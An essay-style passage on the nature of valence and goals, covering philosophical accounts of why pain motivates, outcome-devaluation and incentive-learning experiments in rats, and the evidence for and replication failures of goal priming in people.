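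The argument from attention is harder to answer. People stare at a gruesome accident and say they couldn't help looking because it was so horrible. If their horror contained the command "less of me!", they should look away. An evaluativist expects them to look, since bad things are worth knowing about. An imperativist might reply that curiosity outweighs the command, but the horror itself seems to attract attention.

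Imperativists also offer counterexamples to evaluativism. A trainee doctor and an expert both see that an injury is bad, but only the trainee finds the sight unpleasant. Carruthers answers that both *judge* the injury to be bad, while only the trainee also has the primitive impression of badness. A depressed person may feel bad without feeling bad about anything in particular. Carruthers answers that nothing seems good to this person, and that this itself seems bad. A general and a saint both feel proud when a crowd applauds them, but the saint is mortified by his pride. Carruthers answers that the saint evaluates his achievements as good and his pride as bad. Each answer is plausible. Together they suggest that examples will rarely refute evaluativism, because its defenders can usually find something else for the person to evaluate.

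### The imperativist reply

Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, argue that the two sides need a neutral test for whether a state describes or commands. They start from the claim that a mental state usually carries information about both the world that the senses detect and the behaviour that will follow. They measure this information by how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty. If H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | M) is the average uncertainty that remains once the state M is known, then the information M carries about X is H(X) − H(X | M).

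Martínez and Barlassina propose two tests. On the first, a state describes if it carries more information about the world than about behaviour, commands if it carries more about behaviour, and does both if the amounts are equal. Seeing a leafy tree, for example, carries a lot of information about the tree and little about what the person will do next, while an instruction to move the right hand carries a lot about the hand's next movement and little about the surroundings. On the second test, a state is more likely to describe if it comes early in the processing that leads from the senses to action, and more likely to command if it comes late. They conclude that valence is more like the instruction on both tests.

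If we know only that Sally is having an unpleasant experience, we can't tell whether it comes from a burn, a bad smell or an insult, but we can predict that she will try to make something stop. Carruthers could reply that valence is supposed to carry information about the *value* of its cause, not about what the cause is, and that we do learn that something is probably bad for her. On his account, valence also comes well before action, since other brain areas must still combine it with likelihood and effort and settle conflicts between options. Martínez and Barlassina treat their tests as fallible guides, not definitions. They also point out that nobody has offered an explicit theory of what gives a state evaluative content, so for now evaluativists have no rival test.

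### Why a description or a command should move anyone

Suppose the skin around Sally's burn becomes so sensitive that even a gentle touch hurts, a condition called allodynia. The touch does no harm, and Sally knows it. According to evaluativism, her pain now represents something harmless as bad. But she still wants the touch to stop, which seems reasonable. Aydede and Fulkerson expect that if someone told her the touch was not really bad for her, she would reply, "it is bad, it still hurts!" Her reason is that the pain itself is bad. People don't usually take a pill to get rid of a false representation of damage, and Aydede and Fulkerson argue that evaluativists cannot explain why the pain itself should be bad.

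Bain himself asks, "Why shoot the messenger if you know the message is false?" He points out that grief and fear also present something as bad and are bad to undergo. Aydede and Fulkerson reply that this only gives more examples of what needs explaining. Some evaluativists, including Brian Cutter and Michael Tye, hold that pain is bad only because of its effects, such as exhaustion and distraction.

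Commands about the finger don't explain the sensitive skin any better, since nothing there needs to be put right. Aydede and Fulkerson also doubt that commands motivate by themselves. If the police order protesters to leave a square, the protesters may question whether the police have the right to give that order, and stay. If the police then turn water cannons on them, the protesters have a reason to leave whatever they think of the order. Aydede and Fulkerson think that pain resembles the water cannon. Even if no command came, Sally would have a reason to treat her burnt finger, so her reason does not seem to come from the command.

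"Less of me!" avoids some of this, because it is about the pain and not the finger. Kinakin (2026), in *Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)*, raises a different problem for such contents. Many philosophers who explain how an experience feels by its content also hold that experience is transparent. Someone who tries to attend to her experience of honey notices only the sweetness of the honey. If that is true of all experiences, none of them can be about itself. Kinakin also considers and rejects several other ways such philosophers might explain why people take painkillers. Barlassina and Hayward could reply that pain is an exception to transparency, but they would give up a principle that many allies rely on.

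The functional account can explain Sally's motivation more easily, because it identifies unpleasantness with processing that already pushes her towards action. It is less clear why the frustration of a felt desire should be bad in itself. Aydede and Fulkerson find this claim intuitive but do not argue for it.

The accounts may also be closer than they look. Richard Hall, an imperativist who thinks that an itch has the content "Scratch!", allows that a message might be a command because of where it comes from and what happens to it. Aydede and Fulkerson reply that the explanation would then lie in the message's role, and calling it a command would be a metaphor. Carruthers's account also depends on a role, since a representation of badness leads Sally to the tap only because her decision-making steers away from options represented as bad. If it steered towards them, the same representation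 would make an option attractive. So every account needs a role that links valence to choice, and the remaining dispute is whether valence also describes or commands.

### Pain that the patient does not mind

People with pain asymbolia report feeling pain but do not seem to mind it. The condition is rare and usually follows damage around the insula, a region folded inside the brain. Nikola Grahek, who introduced philosophers to it, thought these patients have pain without its unpleasantness. All three accounts can accept this. The patient may no longer represent the damage as bad, or no longer receive the command "less of me!", or no longer process the information in the way that motivates action.

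Klein has more to explain, because he puts the command in the sensory component, which these patients seem to retain. In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, he argues that Grahek has misdescribed them and that they have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. This would explain why they are also indifferent to threats they see or hear about. Their pain may be normal, but they no longer care about what it commands them to protect. Aydede and Fulkerson object that a healthy person who cares about her body needs only to know that her finger is burnt to be motivated to protect it, so the command is redundant. Bain agrees that the patients have stopped caring about their bodies, but he thinks this changes the pain itself, which no longer represents the damage as bad.

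Klein (2017), in *Pain, care, and the body*, argues that Frédérique de Vignemont's counterexamples to the link between pain and bodily care are weak. Klein and Duval (2023), in *Is pain asymbolia a deficit or a syndrome?*, leave open what kind of condition asymbolia is, and compare the present debate with an old split between German and French medicine. Asymbolia is good evidence that a person can feel pain without having the goal of ending it, but it gives little support to any one account of what people with the condition are missing.

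In a case that looks like the reverse, a man whose stroke had damaged the brain areas for bodily sensation could not feel pain in his left hand. When researchers stimulated the hand with a laser, he reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling that he wanted to avoid, but he could not say whether it was hot, cold or like a pinprick. Barlassina and Hayward took this to be unpleasantness that was not about anything, which would be a problem for evaluativism. Carruthers points out that they left out part of the original report. The man had placed the feeling "somewhere between fingertip and shoulder", so it may have represented something bad in his arm.

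### Must a wanted thing appear good?

Much of what people want has little to do with pain. Lucina, for example, is in the street and wants a taxi. When philosophers extend the evaluative claim to everything that people want or do for a reason, they call it the guise of the good.

One argument that valuation is a description comes from Donald Davidson, through an example that Velleman (1992) discusses in *The Guise of the Good*. A cook wants to improve the taste of a stew and believes that sage would improve it. If the content of his desire is only "I improve the taste of the stew", nothing follows about whether to add sage. If we express the desire as "it is desirable to improve the taste", it gives the cook a reason to add sage.

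Another argument concerns whether people can make sense of what they do. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio within reach, but not to hear anything or for any other purpose. Boswell (2018) explains in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* that the man sees no point in doing this. Someone who acts for a reason does see a point in the action, and that looks very much like seeing some good in it.

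Velleman objects that young children want things long before they have the concept of something's being worth wanting. He also thinks that people can want things *because* they are bad. In *Paradise Lost*, Satan says "Evil be thou my Good". If Satan had merely come to believe that evil was good, he would be a well-meaning fool rather than satanic. Velleman's other example is a man in despair who smashes crockery because it is a worthless thing to do. The man isn't trying to feel better, since that would strike him as one more pointless project.

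Jennifer Hawkins, in *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good* (2008), replies by treating desire as an appearance of goodness, as Stampe and Oddie do. She uses Gary Watson's example of an exhausted mother who, for a moment, wants to drown her crying baby in the bath. The mother does not believe this would be good in any way, and the thought appals her. Hawkins thinks that something about it nevertheless seems good to the mother then. For young children, Hawkins suggests "proto-concepts", which are simpler than adult concepts. Carruthers's primitive impressions of good and bad would serve a similar purpose.

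### Goodness in the attitude

Some defenders of the guise of the good have another reply to Velleman's point about children. A child who believes that the dog is outside takes this to be true without using the concept of truth. If every belief had to include the thought that its content is true, that thought would need another like it, and so on without end. Sergio Tenenbaum argues that goodness is related to desire as truth is to belief. On his view, to want something is to take it as good, and goodness belongs to the attitude, not to its content.

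Velleman thinks this reply proves less than it seems to. A person who imagines that it is raining also represents the rain as real, but she is not judging that it is. Belief counts as a judgement because people regulate their beliefs by evidence, aiming to believe what is true. Desire, according to Velleman, has no such aim with respect to goodness. It aims only at what is attainable, since people can wish for what seems impossible but cannot desire it. So taking something as good, in this sense, amounts only to treating it as something to bring about, which is just desire's direction of fit. Boswell objects instead that the guise of the good was supposed to explain what point a person sees in an action, and he argues that she can see that point only if it is part of the *content* of her mental state.

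Grzankowski (2025), in *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?*, asks whether placing goodness in the attitude really differs from placing it in the content. Suppose I want a big piece of cake. My desire is satisfied if I get the cake, even if eating it does me no good. This seems to show that goodness is not part of the desire's content. Grzankowski replies that it shows only that goodness is not part of *what I want*. Wanting the cake might still consist in a further state that represents my having it as good. The two views would then seem to be the same view in different notation.

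Grzankowski nevertheless thinks the two views differ, and that experiments could in principle decide between them. His discussion is mainly about emotions, but the method applies to desire too. He compares a gear in a watch, which turns with the minute hand but does not represent where the hand is, with a desert ant. If the ant doesn't find its nest where it should be, it walks in widening loops until it does. The best explanation seems to be that something inside the ant stands for home even when home is absent, and that the ant can use it to start and stop the search. If goodness is in the content, there should likewise be something that stands for value, which several processes can use even when nothing valuable is present. If goodness is in the attitude, there should only be a way of handling the representation of the cake.

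Grzankowski does not say which view is right. Carruthers holds that the brain computes an outcome's value and then combines it with likelihood and effort. If he is right, this would favour the content view, because the value would be available to other processes.

### Valence and decisions

In *Pleasure and Desire*, an essay on his 2025 book about how people explain their actions, Carruthers uses valence to explain desire. Many philosophers explain pleasure as an experience that a person wants to have or to continue. Carruthers objects that someone can enjoy finishing a tedious job without wanting the enjoyment to continue or wanting another such job. He instead explains desire through pleasure, arguing that to want something is to represent it with pleasure built in. When Lucina imagines riding in the taxi, her brain responds with some degree of pleasure, which becomes part of how she represents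 the ride. She then compares the ride with walking, which she has represented in the same way.

Carruthers therefore argues that most philosophers are wrong about desire's direction of fit. A desire represents an option as having some degree of value, which it can misrepresent, and does not require the world to change. Someone who falls ill from a virus just after eating chicken may find chicken repulsive for weeks, and her repulsion misrepresents the chicken. Only the intention that results from a decision has the world-to-mind fit that philosophers attribute to desire. In terms of Anscombe's shopper, valence is like a rating next to each item in the shop, and the intention is the shopping list. Carruthers makes one exception, for the automatic urge to act that desires also involve. This urge does have world-to-mind fit, but it influences decisions only indirectly, through the unpleasantness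 of suppressing it.

A defender of the usual view could say that ratings whose function is to determine what goes on the list are already more than descriptions. Carruthers can reply that an expert's report on two medicines is still a report even if it determines which one a doctor prescribes. His view also conflicts with Velleman's claim that desire does not aim to get goodness right. The brain adjusts valence when outcomes turn out better or worse than expected, which looks like an attempt to get adaptive value right. But adaptive value is not the same as what a person judges to be worth doing, so the man in despair could feel some attraction to smashing the crockery while correctly judging it worthless.

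If valence works this way, it can make an outcome a goal without the agent thinking about goals. Sally imagines cold water on her finger. This seems better to her than the alternatives, so she forms an intention and goes to the tap. The water is a means to her goal of relief. On Carruthers's account, she represents the cold water and its value, though on the functional account she need not represent its value. Imperativism comes closest to a content that mentions a goal, because a command specifies something to bring about. But "less of this!" does not describe that outcome as a goal or as Sally's. On each account, the representational claim can be true of her when the self-ascription claim is false.

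The accounts imply different goals for Sally. Carruthers points out that if all decisions depend on valence, and valence is always a command about one's own experience, then people always act to secure experiences for themselves. Sally would then run the cold water only to end her pain. If valence instead represents the burn as bad, she can also be trying to help her finger.

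## A rat pressing a lever: testing for a represented outcome

A hungry rat presses a lever and a food pellet drops into a tray. With practice, the rat presses more often. It may press because it wants the pellet and knows that pressing produces it. Or it may press out of habit, because each pellet has strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing. In that case, nothing in the rat has to stand for the pellet when it presses. Both explanations predict the same behavior. Sally could tell us whether she ran the cold water to help her finger or only to end her pain, but a rat can't explain why it presses, so psychologists needed a test that works without words.

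### Outcome devaluation

They settled on outcome devaluation, a test in which the experimenter lowers the value of an outcome and then checks whether the behaviour that had earned it declines. The test has three steps.

1. Training: the rat learns to press a lever for a particular food, such as sugar pellets.
2. Devaluation: the experimenter makes this food worth less to the rat without letting it press. One method is to let the rat eat the food and then inject lithium chloride, which makes it ill. Another is to let the rat eat that food until it is full.
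3. Test: the rat can press the lever again, but pressing delivers nothing.

The lever delivers no food during the test, so the rat can rely only on what it has already learned. If food still came, a rat pressing only from habit would taste something nasty and press less next time, because the bad taste had weakened the habit. It would soon look like a rat that knew what the lever would deliver. Pressing that earns nothing declines anyway, which psychologists call extinction, so experimenters compare the rats with a control group that also receives no food.

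In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981), hungry rats earned one type of food by pressing a lever and received another type whatever they did. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second. The experimental group then acquired an aversion to the food they had earned, and the control group acquired an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the experimental group pressed less than the control group in the test. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed in whether pressing had produced the food they now disliked, so something in the rats must have connected pressing with one food in particular.

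Skinner's appeal to past consequences has trouble explaining this result, because pressing had brought both groups the same consequence until the test. A behaviour analyst can reply that a rat's history includes its meals and illnesses as well as its presses. But the analyst must then explain how an illness that never followed a press can reduce pressing. An obvious explanation is that the rat has an internal state that stands for the food.

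A later version of the experiment shows more about what that state stands for. Dickinson and Balleine (2010), in *Hedonics*, describe hungry rats that could press a lever or pull a chain. One action earned a salty starch solution and the other a sour one. After drinking their fill of one solution, the rats favoured the action that had earned the other. A rat that wanted only food in general, or an end to its hunger, would have had no reason to prefer either action. Experimenters can therefore partly answer Rajcic and Søgaard's question of whether a mouse is after this cheese or any cheese, by devaluing one kind of food and seeing which actions the animal performs less often. The answer is only partial because the rats may have wanted the starch or just its salty taste.

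### Current values and stored values

Anthony Dickinson's definition of a goal-directed process, which Butterfill (2022) quotes in *Lecture 02*, requires the agent to represent both the causal relation between its action and the outcome and the outcome's current value. A rat has no reason to press the lever if it doesn't want pellets or doesn't know that pressing produces them. Devaluation tests both requirements at once, because a rat can adjust its pressing before tasting the food only by combining what it knows about the lever with what it has learned about the food.

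Suppose pressing a lever yields salty starch half the time, and pulling a chain yields sour starch half the time. A hungry rat values the salty starch at 10 and the sour starch at 8.

One kind of agent, the planner, multiplies the probability of each outcome by its current value. Another kind keeps a single number for each action and forgets what the action produced. After every action it moves the number a tenth of the way towards the value it has just received:

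new value = old value + 0.1 × (value received − old value)

After long training, this number settles at around 5 for the lever and 4 for the chain, matching the planner's results. Both agents then drink salty starch until its value falls to 2.

| | Lever | Chain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents, before devaluation | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | Lever |
| Planner, after devaluation | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | Chain |
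| Stored-value agent, after devaluation | 5 | 4 | Lever |

If the lever still delivered starch, each press would now bring the stored-value agent 1 on average. Its stored value for the lever would fall from 5 to 4.6, then 4.24, then about 3.92. After three presses it too would prefer the chain, and an observer could easily mistake it for the planner. In a test without food, its stored values still shrink, but in the same way whichever starch the experimenter has devalued.

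Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from numerical rewards, call the planner's method model-based and the other method model-free. The stored-value agent has values of a kind, since its numbers make some actions more attractive than others. But the number 5 is assigned to pressing the lever and carries no information about starch. An agent can therefore have values without representing any outcome it values. The simplest habit lacks even these values, since it is only a link of a certain strength between the lever and a movement.

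### Longer training

In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after devaluation, while rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as the controls. To an onlooker, the two groups had learned to do the same thing. The usual conclusion is that longer training had turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

However, Dickinson (1985), in *Actions and Habits*, argued that pressing becomes a habit when the rat loses track of the correlation between its pressing and its rewards, not because of the amount of training itself. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences what happens when it presses more or less. If this is right, even brief training should produce habits when pressing faster makes little difference to how much food arrives, and Dickinson cites evidence that it does.

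For example, suppose a lever delivers a pellet on average once in every 20 presses. A rat that doubles its rate from 10 to 20 presses a minute gets twice as many pellets, 1 a minute instead of 0.5. Now suppose that a pellet becomes available once a minute on average, and the next press delivers it. The same increase in pressing gets the rat only about 0.95 pellets a minute instead of 0.91, because most of the time no pellet is available. Rats tend to form habits sooner under the second arrangement.

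Dickinson's explanation also accounts for an apparent exception. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that rats remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. Their rats had two actions, each with a different outcome, and a rat that switches between actions keeps noticing what each one does. In 2011 Klossek, Yu and Dickinson found something similar in three- and four-year-olds. The children performed actions to see video clips, then watched one clip until they were tired of it. Children who had chosen between two actions during training avoided the one that produced the boring clip. Children who had practised the actions just as often, but one at a time, performed both equally. Perez and Dickinson's *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) builds this idea into a mathematical model in which a goal-directed system that tracks the correlation and a habit system both contribute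 to the rate of pressing.

A rat can press a lever out of habit and still know what the outcome is. Dickinson and Balleine describe an experiment by Coutureau and Killcross on rats trained for so long that devaluation no longer affected their pressing. When the experimenters temporarily silenced the infralimbic cortex, a small region at the front of the brain, the rats became sensitive to devaluation again. Apparently they still represented the food and its value, but the habit had kept this from influencing their pressing. So a failed devaluation test is poor evidence that a rat doesn't represent the outcome. It shows more directly that any such representation is not guiding the behaviour.

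Passing the test is also not clear-cut. Rats usually press less after the food is devalued, but they do not stop. Butterfill asks why habitual pressing would decline at all, and why a goal-directed rat would keep working for food it no longer wants. His answer is that habitual and goal-directed processes can guide the same action at the same time. Strictly speaking, the terms "habitual" and "goal-directed" apply to the processes rather than the action.

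### Habits in people

People seem to do many everyday things out of habit. Butterfill mentions a cinema study in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more than people with a weak habit, even when the popcorn was stale and they disliked it. He also cites a stress experiment by Schwabe and Wolf, which suggests that people may keep seeking a chocolate drink after they have had all they want.

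Psychologists have found it hard to produce such habits by training alone. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported producing them in people who pressed buttons for snacks. After one day of training, participants pressed less for a snack they had eaten their fill of, but after three days they kept pressing. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to make people less sensitive to devaluation by training them for longer, including two to repeat the 2009 result. In 2022 four laboratories led by Eva Pool also found no overall effect of longer training. They found hints that longer training made calmer participants more habitual, and that anxious participants were already habitual after moderate training.

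One explanation is that people can usually suppress a habit if they have time to think. Robert Hardwick and colleagues had participants practise responding to symbols for several days and then changed the correct responses. When they had to answer very quickly, participants often gave the old response, but with slightly more time they gave the new one. A laboratory test without time pressure might therefore miss a habit.

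Researchers can also mistake goal-directed behaviour for habit. Someone may keep pressing a button for crisps she no longer wants because she thinks the experimenter expects her to. Her pressing would look like a habit but would serve a different goal. So a change in behaviour is stronger evidence for the representational claim than unchanged behaviour is against it.

In devaluation tests, mice kept short of food sometimes press the lever less mainly because the food has stopped coming, and only secondarily because it is worth less to them. Without a suitable control group, researchers could mistake this ordinary effect of extinction for evidence of a represented goal.

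### Sugar water and watermelon

So far we have assumed that when a food becomes less valuable to the rat, the rat's estimate of its value falls too. Dickinson came to doubt this partly because of a holiday in Palermo. One hot afternoon he ate his first slice of watermelon in a market square and found it delicious. That evening he was sick from too much red wine. A couple of days later he was thirsty and went back for more, but found the taste disgusting. The illness had given him an aversion to the new flavour, but he still wanted watermelon until he tasted it again.

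He and Balleine repeated the episode with rats. Thirsty rats learned in a single session to press a lever for sugar water, and an injection then made them mildly ill. When they returned to the lever, with no sugar water available, they pressed as much as if they had never been ill. A second group was treated the same way but also tasted sugar water in a separate drinking cage before the test. These rats pressed much less. When the first group later earned sugar water and tasted it, they stopped pressing.

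Changes in hunger can work the same way. Balleine trained rats to press a lever for a new food, some while hungry and some while well fed, and then switched them to the other state. Their pressing did not change unless they had already eaten that food in the new state. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal directed action*, call this process incentive learning. On their account, an animal has to learn what a food is worth in a given state by eating it there, because a need does not directly change the value that guides a goal-directed action.

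In the numerical example, the planner still assigns the salty starch a value of 10 until it tries some and changes the value to 2. Until then, it presses the lever for the same reason as before, but the value it uses is out of date. This is another reason why insensitivity to devaluation does not always indicate a habit.

The second group's behaviour is also good evidence for an explicit representation, one that can change independently. There was no lever in the drinking cage, and pressing had never led to a bad taste. The single drink changed the value of sugar water, and the rats' pressing changed with it. A stored value for pressing would not have changed, so the natural explanation is that the value was attached to a representation of sugar water, which the rats consulted when they had a chance to press.

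Adams and Dickinson's result is consistent with this, although their rats had no separate tasting session. The rats' aversion took several pairings of food with illness, and each pairing after the first let them taste the food again and discover that they disliked it.

### Exceptions

Rescorla's results were harder to reconcile. His rats pressed a lever for one outcome and pulled a chain for another. After he paired one outcome with illness just once, the rats performed the action that had produced it less, even though they had not tasted it again.

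Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, suggest that the difference lies in how close the action is to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, for example pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to earn sugar water. Immediately after their one session with sugar water, eight rats received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received the injection six hours later, too late to make them dislike the sugar water. During that session, the two groups performed each action at similar rates, 5.5 to 6.9 times a minute.

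In the test without sugar water, the rats that had immediately become ill performed the final action less than the others but the opening action just as often. In a second experiment, all the rats became ill immediately and half of them then tasted sugar water again. The extra taste reduced the opening action but had no further effect on the final one. Balleine and colleagues conclude that actions close to the food depend partly on Pavlovian learning, in which signals of food come to provoke reactions directly, and that actions further away depend on the value the rat has learned by tasting.

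A more striking exception comes from work by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, which the LessWrong essay *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* compares with these findings. Their rats learned that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of intensely salty water, and they shrank from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats badly short of salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, before they had tasted salt in their new state.

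These rats' reaction to the lever reflected salt's new value immediately, so tasting is not always necessary. Dickinson and Balleine could reply, using the distinction that Balleine and colleagues draw, that the rats were reacting to a signal and not acting to obtain salt. That reply is reasonable, but it makes incentive learning only one of the ways animals come to value things.

### Feeling as a link between need and cognition

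Dickinson and Balleine use what they call hedonic interface theory to explain why a rat has to taste sugar water again to learn about its own aversion to it. In their account, an animal has reflexes that respond directly to its bodily condition, such as gagging at a flavour that has been followed by illness. It also has a cognitive system that plans with beliefs and values but has no direct access to the body's needs. Conscious feeling connects the two. When the rat tastes the sugar water again, it perceives the flavour and feels nausea at the same moment, and the cognitive system then assigns the sugar water a low value.

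The theory predicts that a drug that blocks the nausea will also block the change in value. Balleine and colleagues tested this in 1995 with the anti-nausea drug ondansetron. Rats that tasted the sugar water again under the drug later pressed more than rats that tasted it again without the drug. Another drug, midazolam, makes food more pleasant for rats, judging by their mouth and face movements. Rats that had eaten a food under midazolam later worked harder for it in a test where they received none.

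When the experimenters gave ondansetron during the test instead, it did not affect pressing. Dickinson and Balleine infer that once feeling has set a value, the value can guide action without feeling. This seems to conflict with Carruthers's view that wanting something means representing it with pleasure built in. Carruthers could answer that the drug suppresses nausea without suppressing the primitive impression of badness, in which case the experiment would not refute him.

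The weakest part of the theory is its claim about consciousness. Ondansetron reduces the rats' rejection movements, but nobody has measured what the rats feel. Dickinson and Balleine maintain that evolution used conscious experience, though they admit it could have used an unconscious link, much as a pressure gauge connects a tank to a computer. The drug experiments support the view that a reaction to the food sets its value, but the results would have been the same if that reaction were unconscious.

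The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2017) distinguishes hunger from desire in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, and incentive learning gives a reason to do so. A rat can become hungry without yet valuing the pellets more, so its hunger and its desire for pellets seem to be different states. Someone who thinks hunger is a desire can answer that it is a desire to eat, which the rat acquires at once, and that only its desire for these particular pellets requires incentive learning.

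In a later talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin proposes that to count as a pleasant or unpleasant experience, a state must evaluate some particular thing and motivate the agent to pursue or avoid it, perhaps by changing what the agent learns. He suggests more tentatively that such experiences feed into further cognition rather than causing actions directly. The rat's nausea fits this description well, since it evaluates the sugar water on one day and reduces pressing on the next. Campero's *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) includes Dickinson and Balleine's interface among 13 features that might indicate such experience in animals or machines. These proposals don't make feeling a requirement for having a goal, and even on Dickinson and Balleine's theory, considerations besides pleasure can give an outcome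 its value.

### Outcomes without value and value without outcomes

A representation of an outcome can also direct behaviour without working as a goal. When a rat hears a sound that has signalled a particular food, it performs more of whichever action earns that food. Dickinson and Balleine point out that this effect persists after the food has been devalued. They think the sound brings the food to mind, and the thought of the food prompts the action whether or not the rat wants the food.

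Burke and colleagues, in *Conditioned Reinforcement and the Role of Corticolimbic Circuits*, describe rats that learned that one light meant, say, banana pellets and another meant grape pellets. The experimenters then added a noise to the grape light and delivered banana pellets. The rats already expected a pellet, so they could learn only its flavor from the noise. Later, the rats worked to produce the banana light or the noise without receiving food. After illness put them off banana pellets, they stopped working for the noise but kept working for the light. Burke and colleagues conclude that the light had acquired a general appeal that no longer depended on the pellets, while the noise appealed to the rats only because it brought banana pellets to mind.

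Castelfranchi draws a finer distinction in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (2022). An animal may react to a situation automatically while expecting a certain result, and getting that result strengthens the reaction. Castelfranchi does not count this expectation as a goal. In his view, an agent with a goal starts from the outcome, compares it with the world and looks for an action that will make the world match it.

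When a rat passes the devaluation test, the food's value affects its pressing before any food arrives, so the rat isn't only checking its expectations afterwards. But the process might still begin with the lever. Seeing it could make the rat think of pressing and then of the pellet, and the pellet's low value could then hold the rat back. Such a rat would meet both of Dickinson's conditions without starting from a goal and searching for a means. Abel and Ho treat sensitivity to devaluation after modest training as evidence of a goal representation. Castelfranchi's stricter definition requires further evidence, such as the rat finding a new route to the food when the lever jams.

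### What the rat need not think

The experiments strongly support the representational claim about some rats, but they support the evaluative claim less strongly. The rat has a state that affects how much sugar water influences its choices, and tasting can change that state. As in the dispute about Sally's pain, the state might describe sugar water as good, command the rat to get it, or merely play a certain role. All three accounts predict that the rat will press less, so that result doesn't favor any one of them.

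The test provides no evidence about whether the rat ascribes goals to itself. The planner in the numerical example multiplies each outcome's probability by its value and chooses the action with the highest product. It has no entry for the thought that salty starch is its goal, and adding one would not change its choice. Evidence that a rat ascribes goals to itself would have to come from behaviour that depends on such a thought. Lucina, who must not drink before her operation, might ask someone to take away the glass by her bed because she knows that she will want it. A rat can press less for sugar water without any such knowledge of its own wants.

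## A person primed without knowing it: goals outside awareness

A rat can work for sugar water without thinking of sugar water as its goal. People can think of their goals as goals, but perhaps they don't always need to. *Motivation*, by Bargh, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, describes a student with an exam on Monday. On Friday afternoon she walks past a picture of her father, whose example taught her to do well at school. Without conscious thought, she takes out her notebook and starts work. In 1990 the psychologist John Bargh proposed that a situation can activate a person's representation of a goal, and that the goal can then guide the person's behaviour without their being aware of it.

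The proposal makes sense only if goals are internal. If Skinner was right that people have no inner goals, the student has no inner goal to be aware or unaware of.

### The word-search puzzles

Psychologists test Bargh's proposal by priming, which means exposing people to words or pictures and seeing whether this changes what they do next. *The Automated Will* (Bargh, Lee-Chai and colleagues, 2001) reported five such experiments. In the first, 78 people solved a word-search puzzle. One group's puzzle contained achievement words such as "win", "compete" and "succeed", and the other group's contained neutral words such as "ranch", "carpet" and "river". Both groups then searched further puzzles for words on a theme, such as foods or colours. The group that had seen the achievement words found more words in these later puzzles.

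Researchers usually express such a difference as an effect size:

d = (average of primed group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

*Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (Harris, Coburn and colleagues, 2013) estimates that the effect size (d) in this experiment was about 0.70, a difference of nearly three words out of 30 in puzzles like these.

A higher score alone does not show that a goal was active. Reading "win" might instead make the next puzzle look like a contest, or make a person livelier. The other experiments tested for signs that would distinguish a goal from these alternatives.

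One sign that the words had activated a goal was that their effect grew over time. Bargh and his colleagues reasoned that a goal gets stronger until the person attains it, while the mere thought of achievement should fade once people turn to something else. When some participants spent five minutes drawing their family tree between the two sets of puzzles, the effect more than doubled. When the second task was instead to form an impression of somebody, the effect of the same words faded over the delay.

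The researchers also looked for persistence and resumption. When an announcement told people to stop making words from letter tiles, primed participants were more likely than controls to carry on. When the experimenter interrupted a word task and then let people choose between returning to it and doing a more enjoyable task with cartoons, primed participants were more likely to return. For evidence of flexibility, the researchers pointed to a fishing game in which players had to make a new decision each season. People primed with words about cooperation returned more fish to the shared lake.

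A habit would not easily explain this, since nobody has practised looking for the word "mosquito" after reading the word "strive". It is less clear that the participants represented an outcome. Someone who has merely become more interested in word puzzles will also keep working after a signal to stop, and will resume after an interruption. To rule this out, an experimenter could lower the value of doing well, as psychologists lowered the value of the rat's food, and see whether the extra effort disappears.

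### Two attempts to repeat the result

Harris and colleagues tried to repeat the first experiment and the one with the delay. Bargh no longer had the original puzzles, so they made new ones. Someone outside the study sealed and shuffled them, so the experimenter could not know which words a participant had seen.

In their first attempt, with 98 people in the analysis, the primed group averaged 17.8 words and the control group 19.4. The difference was in the opposite direction to the one predicted, but small enough to be chance (d = −0.24 after allowing for gender, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.64 to 0.15). In the second, with a five-minute delay and 66 people, the averages were 19.28 and 19.29.

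These experiments would have had a 93 per cent and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.70, but each would have had less than a 20 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.20. So the results are strong evidence against a large effect, but not against a small one. A small effect would also make the original result look lucky. If the true effect is 0.30, an experiment with 78 people will detect it only about a quarter of the time, and an 80 per cent chance would require about 350 people.

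Bargh suggested that the replications might have failed because the experimenter was not in the room. Harris and colleagues answer that other researchers have reported goal priming over the internet. They also point to a possible flaw in the original design, which apparently used only one priming puzzle for each group. If the puzzle with the achievement words had more words along a certain diagonal, and the later puzzles did too, practice alone could have helped that group. The replications used five layouts for each group.

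Harris and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on persistence and resumption. But those experiments also depend on the assumption that reading a few words can give people the goal of doing well, so the failures cast some doubt on them too.

### Averaging hundreds of studies

Defenders of priming rely mainly on meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. In *On Priming Action* (2016), Weingarten, Chen and colleagues summarise their meta-analysis of 352 effects of words connected with an action or a goal, which found an average effect size of about 0.35. In *Priming Behavior* (2023), Dai, Yang and colleagues included other primes too, such as religious words and pictures of money. They found an average effect size of 0.37 across 351 studies and concluded that priming is real.

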